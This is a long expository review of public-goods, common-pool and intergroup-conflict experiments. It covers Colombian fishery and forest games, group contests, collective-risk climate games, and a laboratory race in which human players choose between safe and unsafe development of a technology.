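When users can't watch one another, a government may set a limit and send inspectors. Cárdenas and Ostrom analyse a 1998 experiment that tested such a rule with people from three Colombian villages who depended on nearby forests. In groups of eight, each person chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend extracting resources from a forest. Each earned 645 pesos a round if everyone chose one month, but 155 at the selfish equilibrium of six months.

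After nine rounds without talking, ten groups began to meet face to face before each round. Five other groups learned that one month of extraction per player was best for the group, and that an inspector would check each player with a probability of 1 in 16 and fine her 100 pesos for every month above one. The expected fine was only about 6 pesos per extra month. Extraction fell in the first rounds under the rule, then rose above its level before the rule. Players who had been fined behaved no differently in the next round from players who had not been inspected. The groups that could talk kept their extraction down, though nobody had told them the best choice or threatened them with a fine.

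Cárdenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), in *Local Environment Control and Institutional Crowding-out*, conclude that the rule crowded out people's concern for others. Villagers had balanced their own interest against the group's, but they made more selfish choices under the rule. The usual decline in cooperation over repeated rounds probably doesn't explain the change, because cooperation had been steady over the first nine rounds. But only five groups faced the rule, and no group played the second half without either talk or a rule, so we can't be sure how much of the change the rule caused.

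In real villages, people go on talking after a government imposes a rule. *Centralized and Decentralized Management of Local Common Pool Resources* (Velez, Murphy and Stranlund, 2006) therefore compared talk alone with talk plus a rule. The 300 participants came from three Colombian regions where many people depend on fishing. Groups of five played ten rounds with no rule or talk, then ten under one of five arrangements. The rule set a quota of one unit of fish, with a 10 percent chance of inspection and a fine of either 27 or 165 pesos for each unit over the quota.

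Both fines were small compared with the gain from breaking the quota. Under the payoff formula, a player who takes the maximum of eight units while the other four keep to the quota gains about 443 pesos a round, and her expected fine is 19 pesos at the lower rate and 116 at the higher. The table shows the average reduction in each player's harvest from an average of 4.84 units in the first ten rounds.

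| Region | Talk | Low fine | Low fine and talk | Higher fine | Higher fine and talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean coast | 1.82 | 0.69 | 3.28 | 1.61 | 1.17 |
| Magdalena river | 2.28 | 1.88 | 1.54 | 2.12 | 2.63 |
| Pacific coast | 0.98 | 3.47 | 2.81 | 2.05 | 2.83 |

When groups could already talk, adding a rule improved restraint in three of the six cases, made no significant difference in one and reduced it in two. The low fine should not have affected selfish players, yet by itself it lowered harvests everywhere, probably because people learned from the rule what a responsible harvest was. Weak enforcement therefore sometimes, but not always, undermines restraint. These figures are averages over ten rounds, which could hide early success followed by later failure, like that in the forest game. Each arrangement also had only four groups per region, so some of the differences may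 be due to chance.

Differences between the regions might explain the results. On the Pacific coast, government regulators were most active and people generally agreed that the fishery needed rules. Along the Magdalena, regulators were distant, a local fishermen's association wrote its own rules, and talk did at least as well as almost any arrangement with a fine. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside rules may work better where people already accept regulation, but they treat this as a hypothesis because they studied only three regions.

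### Giving one authority the power to punish

If players misuse fines when information is poor, a group might let one person or body decide whom to punish. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016) found that giving one player this power stopped the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation. But *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) found that letting members decide on each punishment by majority vote raised cooperation and average earnings, both with and without errors in the records.

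A vote might help by pooling information. If three members each see a wrong figure 10 percent of the time, independently, at least two of them will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if they all see the same public record, as in Ambrus and Greiner's earlier experiment, voting can't correct a mistake in it, though it can still stop one vengeful member from fining whomever she likes.

Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let players move between institutions and varied how well they could observe contributions. Players' willingness to give a central authority the power to punish depended on the combination of how observable contributions were and whether cooperators were safe from fines. It remains unsettled whether a central authority with no better information than the players improves cooperation under noise or only prevents some of the waste.

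## Competition between groups and cooperation within them

In the games described so far, one group's choices did not affect any other group, but firms, armies and football teams have opponents. When experimenters pair groups and make each group's earnings depend on what both contribute, a player who keeps her tokens also weakens her group against the other, which gives her another reason to contribute. But her contribution may now hurt the other group, so more cooperation within groups does not necessarily make everyone richer.

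### How a rival changes the return to giving

Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, tested 192 students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. Their ordinary game had four players with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5. In the competitive version, the computer also paired groups at random and compared their total earnings. The group that earned less paid the other twice the difference, and each group's members split the gain or loss equally.

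Suppose a player gives one more token. The fund doubles it, so her group's total earnings rise by 1. This shifts the payment between the groups by 2 tokens in her group's favour, or 0.5 for each of the four members. Her own return is therefore

−1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

Each of her three group mates gains a full token, and each of the four rivals loses half a token. The two groups together are 1 token richer, as they would be without competition, because the payment between them only transfers money. Giving no longer lowers her own earnings, but it doesn't raise them either, so a player who cared only about her own money would have no reason to prefer giving one amount over another.

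Everyone played ten rounds of each version, with new group members every round. Players earned 333 tokens on average with competition and 251 without it. Each token contributed raised the players' combined earnings by 1 token, so these totals imply average contributions of about 13 and 5 tokens out of 20 per round. Contributions fell over the rounds in the ordinary game and stayed nearly level in the competitive one. In a questionnaire afterwards, the students reported that when there was a rival, they saw their group mates more as collaborators, felt more anger at free riders, and felt slightly more guilt about earning more than the rest.

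A prize from outside has a similar effect. Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport (2001), in *Egalitarian vs. Proportional Profit Sharing Rules in Multi-Level Collective Action Problems*, gave 48 students in Arizona 50 tokens a round for 80 rounds, again in groups of four with an MPCR of 0.5. A third of the students played in groups without a rival. The others played in groups that competed in pairs for a prize of 208 tokens. A group's chance of winning was its share of everything the two groups had given, so a group that gave 120 tokens when its rival gave 80 had a 60 percent chance of winning. In one condition the winners shared the prize equally, and in the other they divided it in proportion to what each member had given.

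With equal shares, winning is worth 52 tokens to each member. If all eight players give x tokens, one more token from one player raises her group's chance of winning by about 1/(16x), which is worth 3.25/x tokens to her. She loses 0.5 tokens on it after the return from the fund, so she gains by giving more until 3.25/x equals 0.5, at x = 6.5. With proportional shares, her expected share of the prize is her own contribution divided by the contributions of all eight players, and the same calculation gives 45.5 tokens.

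| Contribution out of 50 tokens | No rival | Prize shared equally | Prize shared by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for selfish players | 0 | 6.5 | 45.5 |
| First ten rounds | 20.9 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Last ten rounds | 8.7 | 21.1 | 40.1 |
| All 80 rounds | 13.6 | 24.5 | 39.3 |

The proportional rule produced the highest contributions, but it is a poor test of group loyalty because it turns the contest into a lottery among eight individuals. It also requires someone to monitor what each member gives. The equal split is a better test. Under that rule, the prize raised contributions by 11 tokens, compared with a predicted 6.5, and at the end they were still more than double the level without a rival. The experiment is small, however. The researchers acknowledge that each condition amounts to a single independent observation, because they reshuffled the groups every round and the 16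 players in a condition all influenced one another.

Other prize rules have also increased contributions. Burton-Chellew, Ross-Gillespie and West (2010), in *Cooperation in humans*, found that players contributed more when their groups competed for money. The top group won 80 percent of a player's endowment and even the bottom group received 10 percent, according to *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance*, which compares the rules used in such experiments. Players were also more likely to see their group mates as collaborators when their group had rivals. Those who did gave more both with and without competition, so this view could be a cause or a result of their giving.

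In most of these contests, one group can win only if another does worse. Ernesto Reuben and Jean-Robert Tyran tested a contest in which every group could share first place if all of them did equally well, and groups below first place lost some of their earnings. Contributions still rose, which suggests that people will contribute more even when their group doesn't have to beat another. This rule also gives groups no reason to want each other to fail.

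Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly concerns trust. François, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, combined surveys with a laboratory experiment. They found that people trusted others more if they worked in firms that faced more competition, lived in states where competition had increased, or moved into more competitive industries. In the experiment, players assigned to groups facing more competition also became more trusting. The comparison between firms is weak evidence alone, because people who choose competitive firms may differ from those who don't, but players in the experiment could not choose their groups. The surveys measured trust in people generally, which suggests that competition does more than make colleagues trust one another. But trust is a belief, and the surveys did not measure whether these workers did more for one another. Firms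 also usually compete by serving customers better, so the finding may not apply to rivals who can harm each other directly.

### Whether a ranking is enough

Some evidence suggests that competition between groups can raise cooperation even when it doesn't change what a token earns. In *Pseudocompetition among groups increases human cooperation in a public-goods game* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012), groups saw how they were doing relative to others, and cooperation rose even though there was no real contest between them. Players who contribute more because of such a ranking may enjoy winning, or they may have mistaken the game for one with a prize.

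Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, got a different result. In their harshest version, the lowest-earning groups dropped out of the game, and contributions became very high. When groups could only compare themselves with others, contributions did not rise. Removing the lowest-earning individuals, regardless of group, did not help either, which makes sense because free riders earn the most within their own groups. Ranking groups therefore sometimes raises cooperation, but giving groups something at stake does so more reliably. Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport suspected that the stake could be small, and pointed to organisations whose departments compete for a commendation or a token sum.

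The stake may not have to involve a rival. *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation* compared contests with thresholds, in which a group earns its reward by reaching a set level whatever the other groups do. The thresholds raised cooperation as much as the contests did. This fits the arithmetic above, because anything that raises the private return on a token to 1 makes giving costless. A target can therefore bring the same benefit as rivalry without giving people a reason to harm each other.

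### When contributions pay for a fight

In the experiments above, a token always created wealth for the giver's group, and the contest decided who received an additional prize or payment. Gary Bornstein, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studied conflicts in which a contribution also harms the other group. His *Intergroup Conflict* (2002) describes "team games" that combine the dilemma within each group with a conflict between the groups. The best known is the intergroup prisoner's dilemma.

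The standard four-player game becomes a game of this kind with one change. There are two groups of four, and each player has 20 tokens. Each token a player gives still earns every member of their own group 0.4 tokens, but it now also takes 0.25 tokens from every member of the other group. The table shows what each player earns when all members of a group make the same choice.

| | Other group keeps everything | Other group gives everything |
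|---|---|---|
| Own group keeps everything | 20 | 0 |
| Own group gives everything | 32 | 12 |

Whatever the other group does, a group earns 12 tokens more per member if everyone in it gives all their tokens than if no one gives any. But if all eight players in the two groups give everything, each ends with 12 tokens, compared with 20 if no one gives. When a player gives a token, she loses 0.6 and her three group mates gain 1.2 in total, but the four rivals lose 1 in total, so the eight players together lose 0.4. If a token took as much from each rival as it paid to each member of the giver's group, universal cooperation would leave everyone with nothing.

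A player still gains 12 tokens by not contributing, but here both groups would be better off if nobody contributed. Contributing is loyal to a player's own group but harms the other, so a high contribution rate is no longer a sign that things are going well.

The threat of a rival makes people contribute more even in this game. When Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef compared it in 1994 with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma within a single group, cooperation was roughly twice as common in the intergroup version, according to *Social motives in intergroup conflict* (Weisel and Zultan, 2016). The difference may not last. When Bornstein, Eyal Winter and Harel Goren repeated both games for 40 rounds in 1996, players again cooperated more at first in the intergroup version, but cooperation fell and the gap disappeared. They attributed the fall to players learning that keeping their money paid better.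 Because contributing in this game means competing with the other group, this learning led to peace. Two groups can also reach peace deliberately, if each holds back as long as the other does, but then each group's members have to act together instead of separately learning to keep their money.

Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, studied a contest in which spending raises a side's chance of winning but creates nothing. Under standard theory, a group should spend no more than a single person would. Suppose that each member of the winning side receives 100 tokens and that a side's chance of winning is its share of total spending. Two selfish individuals competing against each other would each spend 25 tokens. A selfish member of a group of four also weighs the cost of her spending against only her own prize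 of 100, so her whole group spends 25 as well. If the members cared about one another's prizes as much as their own, they would count a prize of 400 tokens, and the group would spend 100.

| Spending by each group of four | Chance of winning | Expected gain per member, after spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 25 (selfish members) | 50% | 43.75 |
| 100 (members who act as one) | 50% | 25 |

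The extra spending cancels out, and greater solidarity on both sides costs every member almost 19 tokens. (The first row assumes that a coin toss decides the winner. Peace of this kind is unstable, because a side that spent a single token would then win for certain.)

Abbink and colleagues found that individuals spent more on the conflict than predicted, and that groups spent substantially more than individuals. Letting group members fine one another raised spending further, though in theory it should have no effect because selfish players never pay to fine others. Fines again overcame free riding, but here the extra contributions were wasted.

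Rivalry can also make people more willing to use such fines. Rebers and Koopmans found that players punished defectors in their own group more when another group was competing with them. The two effects can therefore reinforce each other, because a threat from outside leads members to discipline free riders, which makes the group fight harder and increases the threat to its rivals.

### Helping one's own side or hurting the other

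People who contribute in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma may want to help their own group or to damage the other one, and their contributions don't show which, because every token does both. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, separated these motives by offering two funds. Both benefited the giver's group at her own expense, but one also harmed the rival group.

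In the example above, this would mean adding a fund that pays 0.4 to each member of the giver's group and does not affect the other group. The giver and her group mates earn the same from either fund, so she has no financial reason to choose the harmful one. She might choose it out of hostility, or because she wants her group to finish as far ahead as it can. If all eight players choose the harmless fund, each earns 32 tokens instead of 12.

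Players gave almost exclusively to the harmless fund. This suggests that most contributors in the ordinary intergroup game are trying to help their own group and accept the damage to the other side as a consequence. The result is encouraging about people's motives, but people without any ill will can still produce the losses in the worked example if they have no harmless way to help. The outcome then depends on whether a harmless option exists. When two groups of three played a game of this kind repeatedly, the option significantly reduced the conflict between them.

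Strangers whom an experimenter has just sorted into groups have little reason to hate each other, so Weisel and Böhm (2015) ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*. Even among these groups, the main motive was to help their own side when hostility required actively harming the other. Hostility became important when people could express it by withholding help, especially between groups that strongly disliked each other. Supporters who would not pay to hurt a rival might still refuse to share a benefit, which matters whenever both sides could gain from the same project.

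Weisel and Zultan studied what draws people into a conflict. Their players responded to whether the other group's actions harmed them, but not to whether their own contributions could affect the other group. People who saw the threat as aimed at their group contributed more, while people who saw it as aimed at them personally kept their money. This supports the view that participation is mainly defensive. Two groups can still escalate for defensive reasons, because what one group does to protect itself can threaten the other.

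### Talk within groups and talk between them

Talk is among the most reliable ways to raise cooperation within a single group, but with two groups its effect depends on who talks to whom. In the worked example, if the members of one group promised one another to give everything and kept their word, they would each gain 12 tokens. If the other group did the same, everyone in both groups would be 8 tokens worse off than if nobody had talked.

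In 2012 Timothy Cason, Roman Sheremeta and Jingjing Zhang studied a contest between two groups in which each group's strength depended on its lowest individual contribution. When members could talk within their group, they coordinated better and competed more aggressively, and their earnings fell. When the two groups could talk to each other, the competition became less destructive and earnings rose. Matthias Sutter and Christina Strassmair had found something similar in 2009 with teams competing for a prize, where chat within teams raised effort and chat between teams reduced it. An employer running such a tournament would call the reduced effort collusion, as the buyers in Fonseca and Normann's market might have done. Whether talk between rivals is welcome therefore depends on whether their rivalry benefits anyone else, and this also applies to companies and countries.

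Communication within a group does not necessarily make it more dangerous. In Halevy and colleagues' game with two funds, talking before choosing led members to give more to their own side but did not increase contributions to the harmful fund. This differs from the result of Cason and colleagues, whose players could help their side only by fighting. Talking seems to strengthen whatever form of group loyalty the rules allow.

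Talk between groups probably promotes cooperation less than talk between two people does. *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), a meta-analysis, compares how groups and individuals behave in games that mix common and conflicting interests. Groups are generally more competitive than individuals, and the gap is larger when the participants can communicate freely. Communication may help two individuals cooperate more than it helps two groups, or it may make groups more competitive, and the size of the gap alone isn't enough to tell which. The gap is also larger when the conflict of interest is severe and when members decide together as a group.

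The same analysis found a smaller gap between groups and individuals when the experimenter made the opponent reciprocate, cooperating after cooperation and competing after competition, than when the opponent always cooperated. Groups apparently exploit an opponent who always cooperates more than individuals do, but behave more like individuals when the opponent retaliates.

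## Experiments with destructible resources, collective risk and races

In nearly all the games described so far, players can recover from a bad round. Eight Indiana players who put 80 tokens in the commons lost money, but the next round started with the resource fully restored. A real fishery can collapse, and a single accident can cost a company far more than it saved by hurrying. Some experimenters have therefore designed games in which players can suffer a loss that later restraint cannot repair.

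### A commons that players can destroy

Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, added one rule to a common-pool resource game, under which the game could end early with a probability that rose with the group's total use. A player who took too much therefore risked losing all her potential earnings from later rounds as well as getting a poor return in the current one.

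Their predictions are based on subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each player's plan is still her best choice at every later point in the game. In one version, only a single level of total use was completely safe, and selfish players at the equilibrium ran a substantial risk of destroying the resource. In the other version, a range of low use was safe, and in one equilibrium the group stayed within that range and earned nearly the maximum.

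Where the equilibrium was risky, every group destroyed the resource, most of them quickly. Where a safe equilibrium existed, some groups came close to it but generally could not stay there, and they destroyed the resource too. In both cases, groups lost a significant share of what they could have earned.

The payoffs of the ordinary Indiana game help to explain why the second result is surprising. Suppose each player has 25 tokens and a total of 36 in the commons is safe. A player who invests 4.5 tokens in the commons earns about 166 cents a round, including 5 cents for each token she keeps outside. If she invests 20 instead, she earns 62 cents more, but only once. With ten rounds to go, she has about 1,660 cents to lose, so even a 4 percent chance of ending the game creates an expected loss larger than that gain.

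But this holds only if she trusts the other seven. If she expects them to exceed the safe total every round, the game will probably end soon whatever she does, so she has fewer future rounds to protect and more reason to take what she can now. Walker and Gardner's players could not talk, so they could not easily reassure one another. The result may not hold for groups that can talk.

Blanco, Lopez and Walker (2012), in *The Opportunity Costs of Conservation with Deterministic and Probabilistic Degradation Externalities*, studied a milder danger. Groups of four started with 100 tokens in a shared fund, and each player could move up to 25 of them to a private account. Every member earned 0.5 points for each token left in the fund, while a player earned 0.6, 1 or 1.4 points for each token she took, depending on the setting. In the risky version, each token taken also added one percentage point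 to the chance that the remaining fund would lose half its value.

Without the risk, each token a player takes reduces her payoff from the fund by 0.5 points. With the risk, the first token reduces it by 0.75 points on average. This loss shrinks as the group takes more, because less remains to lose. Once the group has taken 50 tokens, the loss per token is back to 0.5 points, and beyond that it is smaller than in the game without risk.

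A player who earns 0.6 from a token therefore does best to take nothing while the group's total is below 30 and all 25 once the total is above 30. The danger gives selfish players a reason to hold back only if they expect others to hold back too.

Players took less when the risk was present, and their response depended on what they expected the others to take. But they did not cut back enough to make up for the expected damage, so groups did worse relative to the best possible outcome than in the game without risk. Players made their decisions without learning what the others had done, so the experiment measures people's first reaction to a danger, not what they learn from repeated experience with it.

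### Saving together against a disaster

In the destructible commons, players cause the danger by taking too much. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) studied an existing danger that a group can avert only by paying enough. Six players received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability they had known from the start.

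An equal share of the target is €20. The table compares each player's expected earnings if everyone pays that share and if nobody pays anything. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives anything | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
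| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The ten groups that missed the target at 10 percent risk are not useful examples of failed cooperation, because reaching it would have meant each player paying €20 to avoid an expected loss of €4. At 50 percent risk, paying €20 and contributing nothing leave a player with the same amount on average, so only people who dislike risk have a reason to prefer reaching the target.

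The failures at 90 percent risk are harder to excuse. Half of the groups missed the target, although reaching it would have left each player with five times as much on average as ignoring it. They missed it narrowly, which is the worst outcome, because players had spent about half their money and still faced a 90 percent chance of losing the rest. That left them with roughly €2 each on average.

Free riding works differently here than in the standard public goods game. If the other five players have given €100 between them, the sixth can pay the last €20 and keep €20 for certain, or pay nothing and expect €4. Everyone paying an equal share is therefore an equilibrium, as giving the maximum was in the weakest-link game. But if the other five are willing to give €24 each, the sixth can keep all €40. So each player has a reason to wait and see whether others will cover her share, and if several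 players wait, the group can run out of rounds before it reaches the target.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues with rich and poor players. For the first three rounds, the software made three players pay the maximum, which left them poor, and the other three pay nothing, which left them rich. When players then chose freely, the rich went on paying much less than the poor. In another treatment, players could announce in rounds 4 and 7 how much they intended to give by the end, and far more groups avoided the loss. The rich used the announcements to show that they would make up for the poor players' smaller means, and the poor trusted them.

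Milinski and other colleagues added an intermediate target that groups had to reach halfway through the game. Contributions rose towards the deadline, dropped sharply after it and then rose again. The deadline made groups only modestly more likely to reach the final target.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in these games knew the exact threshold for avoiding the loss. In 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold lay. A known threshold almost guaranteed collective action, even when players were unsure how large the loss would be.

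Their 2014 follow-up allows a closer look at why. Groups of ten played a single round. Each player received €31 and could buy up to ten "weak" poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten "strong" ones at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding.

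Suppose the threshold is 150 chips. The ten players can reach it if each buys ten weak chips and five strong ones for €6. Each then ends with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody buys anything. If the other nine have bought their 15 chips, a player who buys none saves €6 but loses €15 when the group falls short, so she has no reason to cheat. But if the others buy nothing, she can't reach 150 alone and should buy nothing either. The group has two possible outcomes and only needs to agree on the better one.

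Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. When the group's total is within that range, one more strong chip reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip also pays her €0.05, so she gets back €0.20 for her €1. The ten players together get back €2, so they would still want her to buy it. This is the same free-rider problem as in the standard public goods game.

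A narrower range makes each chip more likely to be decisive. If the range is w chips wide, a strong chip is worth 0.05 + 15/w euros to its buyer, which exceeds its price only when w is below about 16. Barrett and Dannenberg tested four widths and a known threshold, with ten groups for each.

| Possible thresholds | Value of one more strong chip to its buyer (price €1) | Groups that avoided the loss |
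|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The results change exactly where the calculation for selfish players predicts. But even with the narrowest range, six of the ten groups failed, so a private incentive to cooperate was not enough alone.

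The pledges followed the same pattern. Hurlstone and colleagues report that when the threshold is known, what players propose, pledge and give agree closely. When it is uncertain, they pledge less than they propose and give less than they pledge. Players have good reason to keep a promise when breaking it would bring on the loss, so non-binding communication works well for the players who need it least. Players still give more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

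The uncertainty in Barrett and Dannenberg's games never changed, but scientists studying a real danger may learn more about it as it approaches. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether such news can help a group that began uncertain about the target to reach it. They had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play the ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. If a group missed the target, its players lost 90 percent of what they had left. In one treatment, players knew the target was $120. In the other three, it was a random amount between $0 and $240, which the experimenters revealed only at the end. In two of those three, the experimenters unexpectedly announced in round 6 that the range had shrunk, either to $84–156 or to $108–132.

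Without a warning, cooperation suffered as it had in earlier studies. The wide warning did not help, but the narrow one led people to give more and lowered the chance of the loss, though not reliably.

A rough calculation for selfish players who split the cost equally gives similar results. With no warning, they would stop at about $11 in total and be safe about 5 percent of the time. The best total they could sustain is about $99 after the wide warning, which makes them safe 20 percent of the time, and about $125 after the narrow warning, which makes them safe 70 percent of the time. Timing also limited groups, because each player could give at most $20 in the last five rounds. A group that had given nothing by then could reach only $120, the middle of the narrow range.

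### A race between safe and unsafe development

Each company in a race to develop a technology may gain on its rivals by accepting more danger, unlike in games where players save towards a common target. Formal models of AI races predict that being first can be worth so much that developers cut back on safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a small version of such a race.

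The researchers recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that supplies volunteers for online research, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The software paired each person with a rival, and the two played companies competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Each choice also earned points immediately.

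| Own choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player with more steps won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 each. A winner, but not a loser, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything she had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of her moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. A winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds therefore faced a 20 percent risk if the maximum was 60 percent.

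The next table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race.

| Behaviour | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so there is no social dilemma. At 60 and 90 percent, players are much better off if both stay Safe. But a player who makes a single Unsafe move against a rival who never responds gets half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with little added risk. So even at 90 percent, there is a strong temptation to be slightly less careful than the other side, but not to be reckless throughout.

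Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the shares of Unsafe choices from the second round on were 56.4 and 55.8 percent, respectively. They also expected people who liked risk to play Unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, but these choices did not predict how they played.

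After seeing these results, the researchers added the treatment with a 10 percent maximum, where 64 percent of choices were Unsafe. In a simple comparison, this was significantly more than in the other two treatments. But they ran this treatment later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. When they accounted for such differences in the analysis of later rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

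### Following a rival and falling behind

The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which produce more false leads than planned tests do. The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, a player who had just played Safe, and who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, chooses it about 65 percent of the time after her rival plays Unsafe. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own starting tendency, the figure is about 57 percent, and the effect is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

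This looks like the conditional cooperation seen in public goods games, with players matching a rival's care or haste. But matching a rival can also earn a player more points. When the maximum risk is 60 percent, a player who stays Safe against a rival who is always Unsafe earns 5 points, and one who also plays Unsafe earns 27. The experiment can't show whether players match a rival's haste because they resent it or because they don't want to lose the prize.

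The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to play Unsafe. Being a full step behind, equivalent to two fewer Unsafe moves, raises a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to about 57 percent. This effect is just significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead were instead more likely to play Unsafe again.

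The game's rules may explain part of any effect of falling behind. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could play Unsafe at no risk and earn more points in every round. A losing player who cared only about points would therefore play Unsafe even without the fear of falling behind that Fernández Domingos and Han describe. The rule doesn't hold outside the laboratory, where a company that comes second can still cause an accident.

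Players who began with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe more later, though the link was only marginally significant in the fullest regression. To interpret these patterns, the researchers simulated a population whose members follow one of four rules and sometimes copy others who earn more. Two of the rules are to always play Safe and to always play Unsafe. Of the other two, one starts with Safe and one with Unsafe, and both then copy the rival's last move. When members strongly favoured copying higher earners, always playing Unsafe did best at 10 percent risk, starting Unsafe and then copying the rival did best at 60 percent, and starting Safe and then copying the rival did best at 90 percent. The simulation matched the participants' behaviour better when earnings had little influence on whom members copied and members often changed rules at random. The match therefore shows that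 a few simple rules could produce such behaviour, but it is weak evidence that participants used them.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. A player's move depends on everything both players have done before, so the link between one move and the next may not be causal. Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment doesn't show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without competition. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a serious accident with a real technology may hurt rivals and the public too. In that respect the race differs from the destructible commons and the climate game, where one person's choices endanger everybody's money.

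Participants also had far better information than real competitors do, because after every round each saw the rival's move, earnings, accumulated risk and position. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time. But they could not talk, make agreements or fine each other, and none of the treatments changed what they could observe. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding commitments, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown in later experiments, to test whether these can keep one player's haste from making the other rush too.

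## From laboratory volunteers to resource users, delegates and firms

The racers in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment were volunteers on a website, each deciding alone and playing for a £2 prize. In a fishing village or a company, people often decide together or on someone else's behalf, and they have much more to lose. To find out whether the games apply to such settings, researchers have asked whether people who cooperate in a game also cooperate elsewhere, and whether a change that raises cooperation among students, such as letting them talk, also raises it among other people. Even if a game predicts individual behavior poorly, it may still correctly show the effect of a rule.

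### Forests and fishing grounds

The most favourable evidence comes from people who live off a shared resource. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) reports a study of 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. The researchers used an experiment to identify conditional cooperators among the members and a survey to find out who monitored the forest. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had forests in better condition, and monitoring was one of the main ways conditional cooperators enforced cooperation.

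The groups had been managing their forests before the researchers arrived, so users may have learned to cooperate from being part of a well-run forest. Rustagi's later study of formal rules and civic capital, meaning norms that lead people to make sacrifices for their community, makes other explanations less likely because the effects appeared only among young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, and not among conifers, which cattle avoid. Better soil or rainfall would probably have helped both. Rustagi concludes that successful cooperation requires both rules and civic-minded people who enforce them.

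Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*, judged the restraint of Brazilian fishers by their gear, since wide-meshed nets let young fish escape. Fishers who gave more in a public goods game exploited the fishing grounds less, and so did those who showed more patience in a separate experiment on waiting for money. Patience did not affect giving in the public goods game, as expected, because choices in that game have no later consequences. The two experiments therefore seem to measure different traits, both of which matter for restraint in fishing.

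Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017) found that fishers who contributed more in the laboratory also said in a survey that they were more likely to denounce others for free riding. But people who want to look cooperative may both contribute generously in a game and give flattering answers about themselves.

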